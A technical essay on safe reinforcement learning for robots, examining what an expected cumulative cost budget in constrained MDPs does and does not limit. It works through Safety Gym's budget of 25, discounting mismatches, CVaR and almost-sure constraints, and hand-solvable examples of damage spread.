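# What an expected cumulative cost budget permits on physical robots

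## What an expected cost budget limits

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, for behaviour the designers do not want, and tries to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost under a limit. On a physical robot, the cost can stand for collisions, falls, overheated motors or broken dishes. Most methods limit the *expected* cost of a run, which is an average over all the runs the robot could have. Such a limit permits very different outcomes for somebody who owns one robot, because a scratch on every run can have the same expected cost as a wreck on one run in a thousand.

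A wheeled robot carries trays of parts from a storeroom to a workbench, through a workshop with shelves and people in it. An *episode* is one run, which lasts until the robot arrives or 1,000 time steps have passed. At each step t, the robot is in some state (its position, its speed, the distance to the nearest obstacle), and its *policy*, written π, picks the next action. The policy may be random, so in the same state the robot might brake 70% of the time and swerve 30% of the time. Each step yields a *reward* r_t, for example for progress towards the bench, and a nonnegative *cost* c_t, which here is 1 if the robot is pressing against something and 0 otherwise. The *realised episode cost* is the sum of the costs in an episode that took place, so a run with 12 steps of scraping along a shelf has a cost of 12.

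Many formulations also use a *discount factor* γ, a number no greater than 1, and multiply the cost at step t by γ^t. For runs without a fixed end, a factor below 1 keeps the sum finite, but it also gives later damage less weight. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts as 0.37 and a collision at step 500 as 0.0066, even though both do the same damage. A policy that hits the shelf once in every episode, always at step 500, would fit inside a discounted budget of 0.01.

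### The constrained problem

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It asks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d .$$

The number d is the expected cost budget. E_π is the mean over everything random that happens while the robot follows π: where it starts, who walks past, how the wheels slip, and the policy's own random choices. A designer can add more costs, each with its own budget, as in the general problem statement in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025).

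The word "safe" has a narrow meaning in this literature. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) opens with a robot that should avoid actions that irrevocably harm its hardware, then calls a policy safe if it satisfies the cumulative cost constraints of the CMDP. A policy that wrecks the robot can be safe by that definition if it does so rarely enough to keep the mean cumulative cost under d.

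*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) proves that, in discounted problems with finitely many states, if any policy meets the budget, some optimal policy is stationary, meaning that it chooses actions based only on the current state. Unless the designer includes past damage in the state, such a policy is no more cautious after the robot has been damaged many times than before. The policy may also have to randomise, though with a single budget there is always an optimal policy that does so in at most one state. Szepesvári expects this to raise questions of accountability wherever engineers have to defend a random choice, including in autonomous driving.

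*On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) pointed out that limits on expected frequencies can lead to a unique optimal policy that violates Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the plan has reached. Limits on each sample path, or individual run, do not have this drawback. Suppose the robot in the workshop has an expected cost budget of 10, and a door that is open half the time determines whether it takes the left aisle or the right one. A policy can then incur a cost of 20 in the left aisle and none in the right. Once the robot is in the left aisle, the rest of its plan costs twice the budget, and the policy meets the budget only because the average includes runs through the right aisle.

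### From queues to robots

The basic reference for CMDPs is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), but the problem is older. *Estimation and Optimal Control for Constrained Markov Chains* (1986) took its simple illustrations from queueing systems. In *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*, Altman describes a network that has to admit or refuse calls, where voice, video and data each have their own bounds on delay, lost packets and throughput. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005) give a smaller example, a transmitter that delivers messages faster at higher power but has to respect limits on both average and peak power.

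Averages make sense in a busy network because it carries so many packets that the mean delay is close to what its users collectively experience, and one late packet rarely does much harm. Even there, NYU's *RL network optimization* page notes that methods built for average delay fall short when every packet has a strict deadline. A workshop with one robot has far fewer runs to average over and no spare robot. If the robot tips over and breaks on its third run, it never makes the thousands of uneventful runs that would have restored the mean.

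Constrained Policy Optimization, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, is one of two kinds of method that brought the formulation into robot learning. It updates the policy cautiously and aims to keep the expected cost within budget both during and after learning. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that it scales and that its policies are safe, as they define it, during training, but they find its convergence hard to analyse.

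Lagrangian methods subtract the cost from the reward after multiplying it by a weight λ, which rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. Researchers at DeepMind used one on several robot tasks to minimise energy subject to a constraint on the success rate. Chow and colleagues object that a Lagrangian policy is safe only asymptotically, with little guarantee for the policies that the robot tries during training.

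An expected cost budget is appealing partly because the cost sum has the same form as the reward sum, so the same methods can estimate both. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists more than twenty representative works that use an expected cumulative budget and two that use a limit every episode must stay within.

### Five readings of a limit

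"The cost must not exceed 10" can mean several things. C is the episode total Σ γ^t c_t, which equals the realised episode cost when γ = 1. The last column of the table gives the highest frequency of jammed runs that each reading allows, assuming that γ = 1 and that the workshop robot either runs cleanly or jams against a shelf for all 1,000 steps.

| Reading | Formula | Limit in the example | Jammed runs, at most |
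|---|---|---|---|
| Expected budget | E[C] ≤ d | d = 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance constraint | P(C > a) ≤ δ | a = 10, δ = 5% | 1 in 20 |
| CVaR limit | CVaR_α(C) ≤ d | d = 10, α = 5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Almost-sure limit on the total | P(C ≤ d) = 1 | d = 10 | none |
| Almost-sure limit at every step | P(c_t ≤ ξ_t) = 1 for all t | ξ_t = 0 | none |

The almost-sure limit on the total still allows the robot to scrape something for up to ten steps in every run, while the almost-sure limit on each step rules out any contact.

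Wachi and colleagues sort the field into seven formulations, most of which are in the table. Three limit averages: the expected total cost, the expected (discounted) number of visits to unsafe states, and the expected cost at each step, with a threshold that may change over time. One is a chance constraint, which limits the probability that the robot enters an unsafe state at any point in the episode. The other three must hold with probability one, and limit either the episode's total cost or the cost at each step, the latter with a fixed or changing threshold. A policy can satisfy the limit on expected visits and still enter unsafe states, because the limit applies to the average count. This is easy to miss because Wachi and colleagues call it a "state constraint" and recommend it for robots in hazardous places such as disaster sites.

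Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is not among the seven. Kushwaha and colleagues include it among the risk measures that designers use against rare but severe outcomes, and add that it does not fit the linear structure that makes ordinary CMDPs tractable. It is the mean cost over the worst fraction α of episodes, or, in a form that also works when many episodes tie,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_z\Big\{z+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-z,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

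At α = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case. For values in between, it is still an average, but over fewer episodes, which is why the table shows one jammed run in 2,000 rather than none.

### What follows from what

An almost-sure limit of d on the total cost implies the expected budget with the same d, because if no episode costs more than d, the mean cannot either. The converse is false. The robot that jams on one run in a hundred has a mean cost of exactly 10, but the runs where it jams cost far more than 10 and the others cost far less.

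The expected budget does put a ceiling on how often large totals occur. Costs are nonnegative, so for any threshold a > 0 the total C is at least a whenever C ≥ a, and at least 0 otherwise. Taking means on both sides gives a · P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C], hence

$$P(C\ge a)\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{a}\ \le\ \frac{d}{a}.$$

This is Markov's inequality. With d = 10, at most one episode in ten can cost 100 or more, and at most one in a hundred can cost 1,000 or more. For totals of 10 or below, the bound is at least 1 and rules nothing out, so the budget allows a collision in every episode. The jamming robot meets the bound exactly at a = 1,000, so a tighter guarantee requires knowing something about the robot or the policy beyond the budget.

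Under the inequality, a budget of d = δa keeps the probability of a total cost of a or more at or below δ. If even one contact step is too many (a = 1, with no discounting) and one bad run in a thousand is tolerable, the budget has to be 0.001. Conversely, a chance constraint limits the mean only if the cost of bad episodes is capped. The workshop episode ends after 1,000 steps, so a 5% chance of exceeding 10 allows a mean of up to 0.95 · 10 + 0.05 · 1,000 = 59.5, nearly six times the expected cost budget.

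CVaR lies between the mean and the worst case. Since max(C − z, 0) is at least C − z and 1/α is at least 1, the expression inside the minimum is never below E[C], so a CVaR limit implies the expected budget with the same d. It also implies the chance constraint P(C > d) < α, because if at least a fraction α of episodes cost more than d, the worst fraction α would all cost more than d, and so would their mean. Conversely, an expected budget limits CVaR, since setting z = 0 gives CVaR_α(C) ≤ E[C]/α. An expected budget of 10 therefore limits the mean cost of the worst 5% of episodes to 200, but doesn't guarantee any lower limit.

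A limit on the cost of each step also limits the total cost of an episode. If c_t ≤ ξ at every step, then C ≤ ξ(1 + γ + γ² + …) ≤ ξ/(1 − γ) for γ below 1, so setting ξ = (1 − γ)d guarantees C ≤ d. Converting an episode limit into an equivalent step limit requires a threshold that changes with the cost already incurred. Wachi and colleagues show that an almost-sure limit on the total is equivalent to a step limit whose threshold is the remaining budget, the part of d that the episode has not yet used (with a correction for discounting). They similarly rewrite the expected budget as a series of limits on the expected cost of each step. These thresholds depend on the policy's own average cost earlier in the run, and no list of thresholds fixed in advance would allow exactly the same policies.

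When d = 0, a limit on expected cost is equivalent to an almost-sure limit. If E[C] ≤ 0, Markov's inequality gives P(C ≥ a) = 0 for every positive a, so C = 0 with probability one. If γ > 0, every c_t is then zero too. The proof requires nonnegative costs. If designers gave negative costs as credit for careful driving, a robot could use credit it had earned earlier to offset the cost of a crash. Szepesvári uses the zero threshold to forbid states, with a reward of −1 in a forbidden state and 0 elsewhere. He also sets the discount factor to zero, which must be a mistake, because then only the first step would count.

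A designer who wants no collisions could in principle keep the CMDP and set d = 0. But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* that with a budget close to zero, the learner often either stops improving or still ends up with a cost above zero. They attribute this to episodes of thousands of steps, in which violations are easy to commit and the actions responsible are hard to identify. Test runs also can't confirm that the expected cost is zero. A robot that fails on one run in a hundred has about a 5% chance of completing 300 test runs without a failure.

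### Totals over an episode, limits at a step

Researchers disagree about which reading suits a robot. Zhang and colleagues hold that a limit on the episode's total fits energy consumption and resource use, where amounts add up, but that avoiding accidents and damage requires a limit at every decision step. Kushwaha and colleagues give a supporting example of a motor whose torque limit must hold at each step because exceeding it even once can do irreversible damage. Chow and colleagues think it more natural to define safety over the whole trajectory than over particular state-action pairs, and point to robot motion planning, resource allocation and finance.

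The mechanics support Chow and colleagues' argument. When the workshop robot enters a corner too fast, it has touched nothing yet and its cost is still zero, but no action available at the next step can prevent a collision. Zhang and colleagues concede that limiting only the immediate cost is problematic, since some actions have long-term effects and a single step may be too short to recover. They propose limiting the expected future cost from every state the robot visits, which is still a sum along the trajectory. Unlike the ordinary budget, this limit does not let the robot offset a high cost in one situation with a low cost in another. The plan that incurs a cost of 20 in the left aisle and none in the right would violate the limit as soon as the robot turned left.

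A limit on expected cost at every step still allows some contact. The step limit that Zhang and colleagues start from is itself an expectation, E[c_t | s_t] ≤ ε, and they note that it implies the episode budget when ε = (1 − γ)d. With γ = 0.99 and d = 1, ε is 0.01, which allows a 1% chance of contact at each step. A robot that used its full allowance over 1,000 steps would make contact ten times per run on average, and if the chances were independent, about one run in 23,000 would have no contact.

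I think the dispute over steps and episodes confuses two choices: whether to add up cost along a run, and whether to average that total over all the runs that could have happened. Chow and colleagues are right that the run is the natural unit for most kinds of damage, but their argument about trajectories doesn't require averaging. An almost-sure limit on the total cost applies to each run without averaging across runs. Such a limit usually reduces reward somewhat, as Wachi and colleagues warn, but it did not originate in robot learning. *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* (Piunovskiy, 2006) considers a discounted loss that must almost surely stay below a given value, converts the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process without constraints, and applies the method to a queue.

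## Safety Gym: a budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode

In much of the research on safe robot learning, the expected cost budget is 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. The number comes from Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They begin the paper with a stricter stated goal, that robots that interact with humans should never injure them while exploring. In its announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI compared this goal to a self-driving car learning to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

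### Robots, hazards and a limit

Safety Gym has three robots. Point slides on a flat plane, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each has to reach a series of goal positions, press a series of buttons or push a box to a target, in a layout that changes at the start of every episode. The things to avoid include hazards (circles on the floor with no physical substance), fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. Pressing the wrong button also counts as unsafe. In the experiments, the cost is 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction, whatever its source, and 0 otherwise.

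Safety Gym sets no budget because Ray and colleagues think the human designer should choose the threshold. For their own experiments they set d = 25, which they list with hyperparameters such as network and batch sizes and do not justify. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the limit corresponds to a *cost rate* (unsafe steps divided by all steps) of 0.025.

Averaged over the 18 tasks with constraints, the two Lagrangian methods came close to the budget but earned only 24% and 33% of the reward of PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the cost. Constrained Policy Optimization kept 78% of the reward, but its excess over the budget was 59% of PPO's. This excess contradicted earlier results from Achiam's group, and Ray and colleagues attribute it to approximation errors that arise on harder tasks.

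Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the benchmark on newer software in *Safety-Gymnasium*. They kept the three robots and added others, along with tasks in which a running robot must obey a speed limit. Many of the original settings carried over. The *Lagrangian Methods* documentation for their algorithm library, Safe Policy Optimization, gives the same training lengths as Safety Gym: 10 million steps, or 100 million for Doggo.

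Papers from 2026 still use the limit of 25. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it for all its off-policy algorithms, which learn from stored experience. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, call it the default and also test 15 and 5. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) uses 25 as the pass mark for every method, including three that train without a budget.

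Other papers set different limits. *Safe CoR* (2024) uses 0.025 for the goal task and 0.02 for the button task, which correspond to 25 and 20 if they are rates per step over 1,000 steps. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to 0, and *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark with piano-playing robot hands, tries limits on motor power from 4.32 to 144.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) argues for setting a separate limit for each task, because a limit that is too loose or too tight can't be used to tell methods apart. With a uniform limit of 20, returns on the pushing and button tasks fell to near zero for every method. A limit chosen this way depends on how hard the task is, not on how much contact a machine can survive.

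### Three policies with the same mean

Three different policies for the Car robot could all have a mean cost of 25. The first spends 25 steps in a hazard in every episode. The second spends 50 steps in a hazard in half of its episodes, at random, and none in the others. The third, on average, avoids hazards in 39 out of 40 episodes and spends all 1,000 steps of the remaining one in a hazard.

| | 25 every time | 50 half the time | 1,000 once in 40 |
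|---|---|---|---|
| Mean episode cost | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Cost rate | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Standard deviation across episodes | 0 | 25 | 156 |
| Episodes with no unsafe step | 0% | 50% | 97.5% |
| Episodes above 25 | 0% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 95th percentile | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| 99th percentile | 25 | 50 | 1,000 |

Safety Gym's protocol records mean episode reward, mean episode cost and the cost rate over the whole of training. If each policy had also averaged 25 unsafe steps per episode throughout training, their cost measures would be identical, and the policy with the most reward would rank first. Ray and colleagues also rank any agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that satisfies it. By that rule, the policy with the disastrous episodes ranks above one that brushes a hazard for 26 steps in every episode.

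They note that a training run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady run, and they consider the unsteady run clearly less desirable. This addresses only part of the problem, because they are talking about changes from one stage of training to the next, and the third policy is erratic even after learning has stopped.

The third policy's learning curve would jump between batches. Point and Car train in batches of 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. In about 47% of batches, the policy would have no bad episodes and a mean cost of zero. In the rest, the mean cost would be at least 33. A reader could easily mistake these jumps for unstable learning, and averaging over three random seeds (separate training runs that start from different random numbers) would flatten them.

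Many tables also print a standard deviation after the mean, but what it measures varies between tables. *Safe Score Matching* averages over 50 test episodes per seed, then takes the standard deviation of the five seed averages. If all five seeds had learned the third policy, its entry would typically read about 25 ± 22. With 5,000 test episodes per seed it would read about 25 ± 2, so more thorough testing would make the disasters harder to see. But with only 50 episodes, there is a 28% chance that a given seed's test includes no disasters, making its average cost zero.

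Averaging over seeds can also hide a bad policy among good ones. *Safe Score Matching* reports a mean cost of 391.7 ± 536.3 for a method called RAC on a task where a simulated cheetah has to stay below a speed limit. Two of the five trained policies broke the limit at almost every step and the other three almost never did, so none had a cost near the mean. Somebody who trained a single robot this way could get either kind of policy.

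Liu and colleagues test each method on 500 episodes, 100 for each of five seeds, and report large spreads in cost. Constrained Policy Optimization averages 29.6 ± 108.5 with the Car robot on the easier goal task. With the Point robot it averages 19.4 ± 41.4, which meets the budget even though the standard deviation is about twice the mean. A Lagrangian method on the cheetah task has a cost of 195.3 ± 389.3. That result could come from one policy in five violating the limit nearly all the time, or from all five doing so in a fifth of their episodes. Results for each seed would show which.

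Two more numbers are enough to distinguish the three policies in the table: the share of episodes with any unsafe step, and the mean number of unsafe steps in those episodes. These are 100% and 25 for the first policy, 50% and 50 for the second, and 2.5% and 1,000 for the third. Multiplying the two gives the mean over all episodes, which is 25 for each policy. Either number alone can mislead. For example, the share alone makes the third policy look safest, because 97.5% of its episodes have no unsafe steps. A percentile set too low can also mislead, since the third policy's 95th percentile is zero unsafe steps.

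Some recent papers report part of this. *SB-TRPO* reports a safety probability alongside reward and cost. On a version of the Car goal task with a fixed layout, *Safe Score Matching* reports a mean cost of 1.00 and no violation in 93.5% of episodes, so episodes with violations averaged about 15 unsafe steps. A fuller report would also give a high percentile of episode cost or the cost of the worst episode, and the number of episodes measured.

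### Discounted theory, undiscounted score

Ray and colleagues limit the plain sum of costs over a finite episode. Ji and colleagues define the cost as a discounted sum over an infinite run, with γ below 1, and Liu and colleagues write their constraint in the same way. The two versions give very different numbers. If each step of a 1,000-step episode has a 2.5% chance of being unsafe, the expected undiscounted cost is 25. With γ = 0.99, it is

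$$\sum_{t=0}^{999} 0.025\cdot 0.99^t \;=\; 0.025\cdot\frac{1-0.99^{1000}}{1-0.99}\;\approx\; 2.5 .$$

In general, an undiscounted budget d over T steps corresponds, for violations at a steady rate, to a discounted budget of

$$d_\gamma=\frac{d}{T}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.999, a budget of 25 becomes 15.8 after discounting. The error matters most when a designer applies Safety Gym's budget of 25 directly to a discounted sum. With γ = 0.99, this would allow a steady rate of 25% unsafe steps, or 250 per episode.

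The conversion holds only if unsafe steps occur at a steady rate. If all 25 came at the start of the episode, they would count as 22 after discounting, not 2.5.

Published code does not always follow the formula in the theory section. In OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, the function that adjusts the Lagrangian weight subtracts the cost limit from the mean episode cost in the training log, without discounting. If the log holds the plain sum of costs over each episode, which the benchmark uses for scoring, a limit of 25 in this code means an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode.

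The equations of Liu and colleagues instead base the weight on the gap between d and the output of a *cost critic*, a neural network that estimates discounted future cost. If implemented literally with d = 25 and γ = 0.99, they would tolerate the 250 unsafe steps. But the five methods they compare with their own all end with mean costs between 16.5 and 27.3 on the three navigation tasks. Results so close to 25 suggest that the implementations convert the limit somewhere, though the equations don't. Anyone who reuses a budget therefore needs to know γ, the episode length and whether the program compares the limit with the discounted or the undiscounted sum of costs.

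### When the unsafe step is a collision

Ray and colleagues use a constraint instead of the usual method, which subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward, because a designer can't work out in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. Another reason is that a fixed penalty doesn't account for safety during training.

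Ray et al. also expect a separate cost function to transfer better between tasks, since a rule against striking humans applies whatever the robot is building. They think safety requirements generally have a saturation point, marked by the threshold d, below which reducing the cost further doesn't make the system meaningfully safer.

These are good reasons to have a constraint, but they don't favour a limit on the average over any other kind. Ray and colleagues mention chance constraints and CVaR as options within the same framework. They come closest to defending a sum when they argue for the cost rate, saying that equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk. If so, the three policies in the table are equally risky.

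Within the simulator, that is a reasonable assumption. A hazard is only a circle on the floor, so a robot can drive into it and out again undamaged, and 1,000 steps inside are much like 40 visits of 25 steps. Ray and colleagues say that practical safety problems in robotics inspired their environments, but that the environments do not simulate those problems exactly.

The saturation point doesn't carry over to real collisions, because few robot owners would say that going from 25 collisions per run to none makes no meaningful difference. The cost of 1 per unsafe step also measures how long contact lasts but not how hard it is. A robot that leans gently against a wall for 25 steps uses up the whole budget, while one that hits the wall at full speed and bounces off after a single step uses 4% of it. Even the measured duration depends on the controller, because a robot that picks actions twice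 as often records twice the cost for the same scrape.

Safety Gym episodes have a fixed length and continue after an unsafe step, so a policy that keeps doing damage keeps adding to its cost. On hardware, a serious crash may end the run. A policy that crashed the robot beyond repair in the first second of every run would then have a mean cost of 1, which is within the budget of 25.

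## A two-action example: how damage spreads when the average is met

The three Car policies with a mean cost of 25 were hypothetical, and a learner might never arrive at anything like them. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to solve by hand, in which the best policy of the usual kind causes damage that varies widely.

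The robot starts in one state and has two actions. Going left earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and leaves the robot in the same state. Going right ends the episode and earns nothing. There is no discounting. A physical example is a gripper that pulls castings out of a bin, gets one scratch per casting and can stop at any time.

### Five scratches on average

A stationary policy looks only at the current state, which here is always the same, so it can differ from other stationary policies only in its probability p of going left. If N is the number of times the robot goes left before it first goes right, then

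$$P(N=k)=p^k(1-p),\qquad \mathbb{E}[N]=\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

N is both the reward and the damage, so a higher p means more of both. Under an expected budget of c, the best p uses the whole budget. Setting the expected damage, p/(1 − p), equal to c gives p = c/(1 + c).

For c = 5, the robot goes left with probability 5/6, which is equivalent to rolling a die before each casting and stopping on a six. In 17% of episodes, the first roll is a six and the episode ends with no damage and no reward. The damage exceeds 5 when the first six rolls contain no six, which happens in 33% of episodes ((5/6)⁶). It is at least 20 in 2.6% of episodes ((5/6)²⁰) and exactly 5 in only 6.7%.

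| Expected budget c | No damage | Damage above c | Damage at least 4c | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 6.3% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 17% | 33% | 2.6% | 5.5 |
| 25 | 3.8% | 36% | 2.0% | 25.5 |

The standard deviation is √(c(1 + c)), which is always a little more than the budget c. As c grows, the share of episodes above budget approaches 1/e, or about 37%. The budget allows much worse distributions than this one. By Markov's inequality, a budget of 5 allows damage of 20 or more in up to a quarter of episodes.

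### A policy that counts

If the robot instead goes left five times and then right, its damage is 5 in every episode. The mean damage and the mean return are the same as with the die, but there is no spread.

This policy also satisfies the expected budget and is optimal under it. Every unit of reward comes with a unit of damage, so no policy, with or without memory, can average more than 5 units of reward while averaging at most 5 units of damage. The same is true of a much worse policy, which goes left 1,000 times in one episode out of 200, chosen at random, and goes right immediately in the others.

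Castellano and colleagues plot the damage of the memoryless policy for several values of c, next to that of a counting policy that always stops at 5. They take the wide histograms as a hint of a shortcoming in expected constraints. But their comparison changes both the constraint and the policy's memory. The expected budget allows the damage to spread but doesn't force it to, because it gives a learner no reason to prefer counting to choosing at random. The spread becomes unavoidable when the learner searches only among stationary policies, because p = 5/6 is then the single best choice.

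### Why an average needs no memory

Researchers usually search only stationary policies because, when the constraints are on expected values, considering other policies would not improve the result. The expected total cost or reward depends only on how often, on average, the robot takes each action in each state. Two policies with the same average counts therefore have the same expected reward and cost, even if their individual runs differ.

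The proof in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses this to remove memory from a policy. Take any policy, and let ν(s, a) be the expected number of times that it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Let ν(s) be the expected number of visits to s, counted the same way. Then the stationary policy

$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\frac{\nu(s,a)}{\nu(s)}$$

has the same counts in every state. The same recipe works in the two-action example without discounting. The counting policy is in the starting state six times per episode and goes left on five of them, so its stationary copy goes left with probability 5/6. The recipe has turned the policy with no spread into the die.

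An earlier result, by Derman and Strauch (1966) in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, preserves a little more of the original policy. They proved that for any rule with memory, a rule using only the time and the current state can give each pair of state and decision the same probability at every step as the original rule does. In the two-action example, a clock is as good as a counter, because a robot that has gone left for t steps has t units of damage.

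For total costs without discounting, the theory needs more conditions. Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013), in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, show that stationary policies suffice even if some policies never end the episode. One of their assumptions is that the best value without constraints is finite. That assumption fails here because an unconstrained robot could go left forever. But the two-action example doesn't need the theorem, since no policy within the budget can average more than c and the stationary policy reaches c.

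*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves that a discounted CMDP has an optimal policy that stops randomising after some step and is stationary from then on. The number of constraints limits how much this policy randomises in any run, whereas an optimal policy that is stationary from the start may have to keep randomising indefinitely.

### Why a limit on every episode needs memory

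Suppose instead that the damage must almost surely stay within Δ, so P(N ≤ Δ) = 1. Castellano and colleagues use the same example to prove that stationary policies are not enough. If p is above zero, the robot goes left Δ + 1 times in a row with probability p^(Δ+1), which is also above zero, so the only stationary policy that meets the limit always goes right. That policy earns nothing, while the counting policy earns Δ.

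Relaxing the requirement that damage stay within the limit "with probability one" doesn't help the stationary policy much. If 1% of episodes may exceed five units of damage, the policy needs p⁶ ≤ 0.01, so p can be at most 0.46 and the mean return at most 0.87. A gripper that can't keep track of the scratches it has made would have to leave more than 80% of the castings in the bin. Castellano and colleagues add the remaining budget to the state, which lets the robot track its damage, and prove that policies that are stationary in this larger state are sufficient.

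### When damage is a matter of luck

In a second version of the example, going left still earns a unit of reward but causes damage only with probability 0.6. The expected damage of a stationary policy is then 0.6p/(1 − p), which equals c when p = c/(0.6 + c). With c = 5, the robot goes left 89% of the time. Its damage has exactly the same distribution as before, because the robot still has a one-in-six chance of stopping before it next causes damage.

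The counting policy goes left until it has taken five units of damage, then goes right. Castellano and colleagues say that the policy "remains unchanged", which is true only if it counts damage, not moves. Each unit of damage takes 1/0.6 moves on average, so the mean return is

$$\frac{5}{0.6}\approx 8.33,$$

with a standard deviation of √(5 · 0.4)/0.6 ≈ 2.4. The caption to their histogram describes the returns as tightly concentrated around 10. That is somewhat high, because the most common return is 7 and only 27% of episodes reach 10 or more.

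The stationary policy's mean return is c/0.6, so doubling the budget doubles it, although they also describe the return as essentially insensitive to c. The most common return is zero whatever the budget. With c = 5, the mean is 8.33, the same as the counting policy's, but the standard deviation is 8.8.

Here a clock can no longer replace a damage counter. Applying Derman and Strauch's construction to the counting policy gives a policy that stops after each number of moves exactly as often as the original, without tracking the robot's damage. The mean damage is still 5 and the mean return still 8.33. But about 36% of episodes now have more than five units of damage, because some long runs happen to be unlucky and the policy has no way to detect which ones. A robot with only a clock could guarantee the limit by stopping after five moves, which would reduce the return from 8.33 to 5.

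### Judging a plan from its start

An older objection comes from operations research. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* gives an example that violates Bellman's principle, because the right action in a state depends on something that can no longer happen. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) reproduces the example with numbers.

A process starts in state x and moves with equal probability into one of two branches. In the first, it spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever is decided. In the second, it reaches a state y with two options. Option a pays $10 per step and option b pays $20, but under b the process spends 10% of its time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states may not exceed 12.5%.

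Someone who started at y would choose b, since 10% is within the limit. But someone who reached y from x must choose a, because b would bring the overall average to 0.5 · (20% + 10%) = 15%. The unlucky branch uses so much of the limit that only 5% remains for y. At y, this person knows that the unlucky branch did not happen, but still has to give up $10 per step because of it.

Szepesvári gives a similar example with a stationary policy. If a run starts in the left of two states with probability β above one half, the best policy stays there with probability (2β − 1)/β. For β = 1 it never moves, and for β = 0.75 it stays two-thirds of the time. The robot has the same position and options in both cases, but when β = 0.75, runs that start in the other state leave slack in the average that runs starting on the left can use.

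### Recklessness in rare situations

In Haviv's example, the expected constraint makes the decision-maker too cautious. It can also have the opposite effect. Suppose the workshop robot may average 10 contact steps per run and its ordinary runs average 8. With probability q, a delivery blocks the aisle, and the robot can either wait or force its way past. If x is the mean number of contact steps on blocked runs, the budget requires

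$$qx+(1-q)\cdot 8\le 10,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x\le\frac{10-8(1-q)}{q}.$$

If the aisle is blocked on half of all runs, x can be at most 12. If it is blocked on one run in a hundred, the limit rises to 208. At one in a thousand, the limit is 2,008, more than the 1,000 steps in a run, so the budget no longer restricts what the robot does when it meets a delivery. Forcing a blocked aisle is no safer in this case, but blockages are too rare to push the average over the budget.

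The budget lets the robot be reckless in rare runs because they add little to the average, but whether it does so depends on the rewards. A policy that can randomise might instead use the remaining two steps to cut corners in ordinary runs, if that earned more reward per contact step.

Chong and colleagues make the same point with a lottery. A person wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke to 30%. Without a win, the sensible choice leaves them broke 20% of the time. After a win, which has probability ε, the constraint allows a share of 0.2 + 0.1/ε. They note that squandering the winnings is optimal if ε is below 1/11. By their formula, the allowed share already reaches 100% at ε = 1/8, so at that probability or below, the constraint places no limit on a winner.

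*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that can drive through either of two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks do 10 units of damage to the wheels. Tunnel B is certainly smooth. The budget allows an expected damage of 5. The rover has a sensor that can warn of rocks and is right 80% of the time.

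The expected damage in tunnel A rises to 8 if the sensor reports rocks there and falls to 2 if it reports smooth ground. The two reports are equally likely, so always taking tunnel A has an expected damage of 5, which meets the budget. In a simplified version, this plan is optimal, earning 12 against 10 for a plan that commits to tunnel B at the outset. In half of all runs, the rover therefore drives towards probable rocks even though a smooth tunnel is available.

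Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction" and blame the formulation, not the algorithms that solve it. Banning random policies wouldn't help, because the rover's plan is already deterministic. Planning again after the sensor report wouldn't help either. A rover that applied the budget of 5 again at that point would switch to tunnel B, but it would earn less on average than if it had chosen B from the start.

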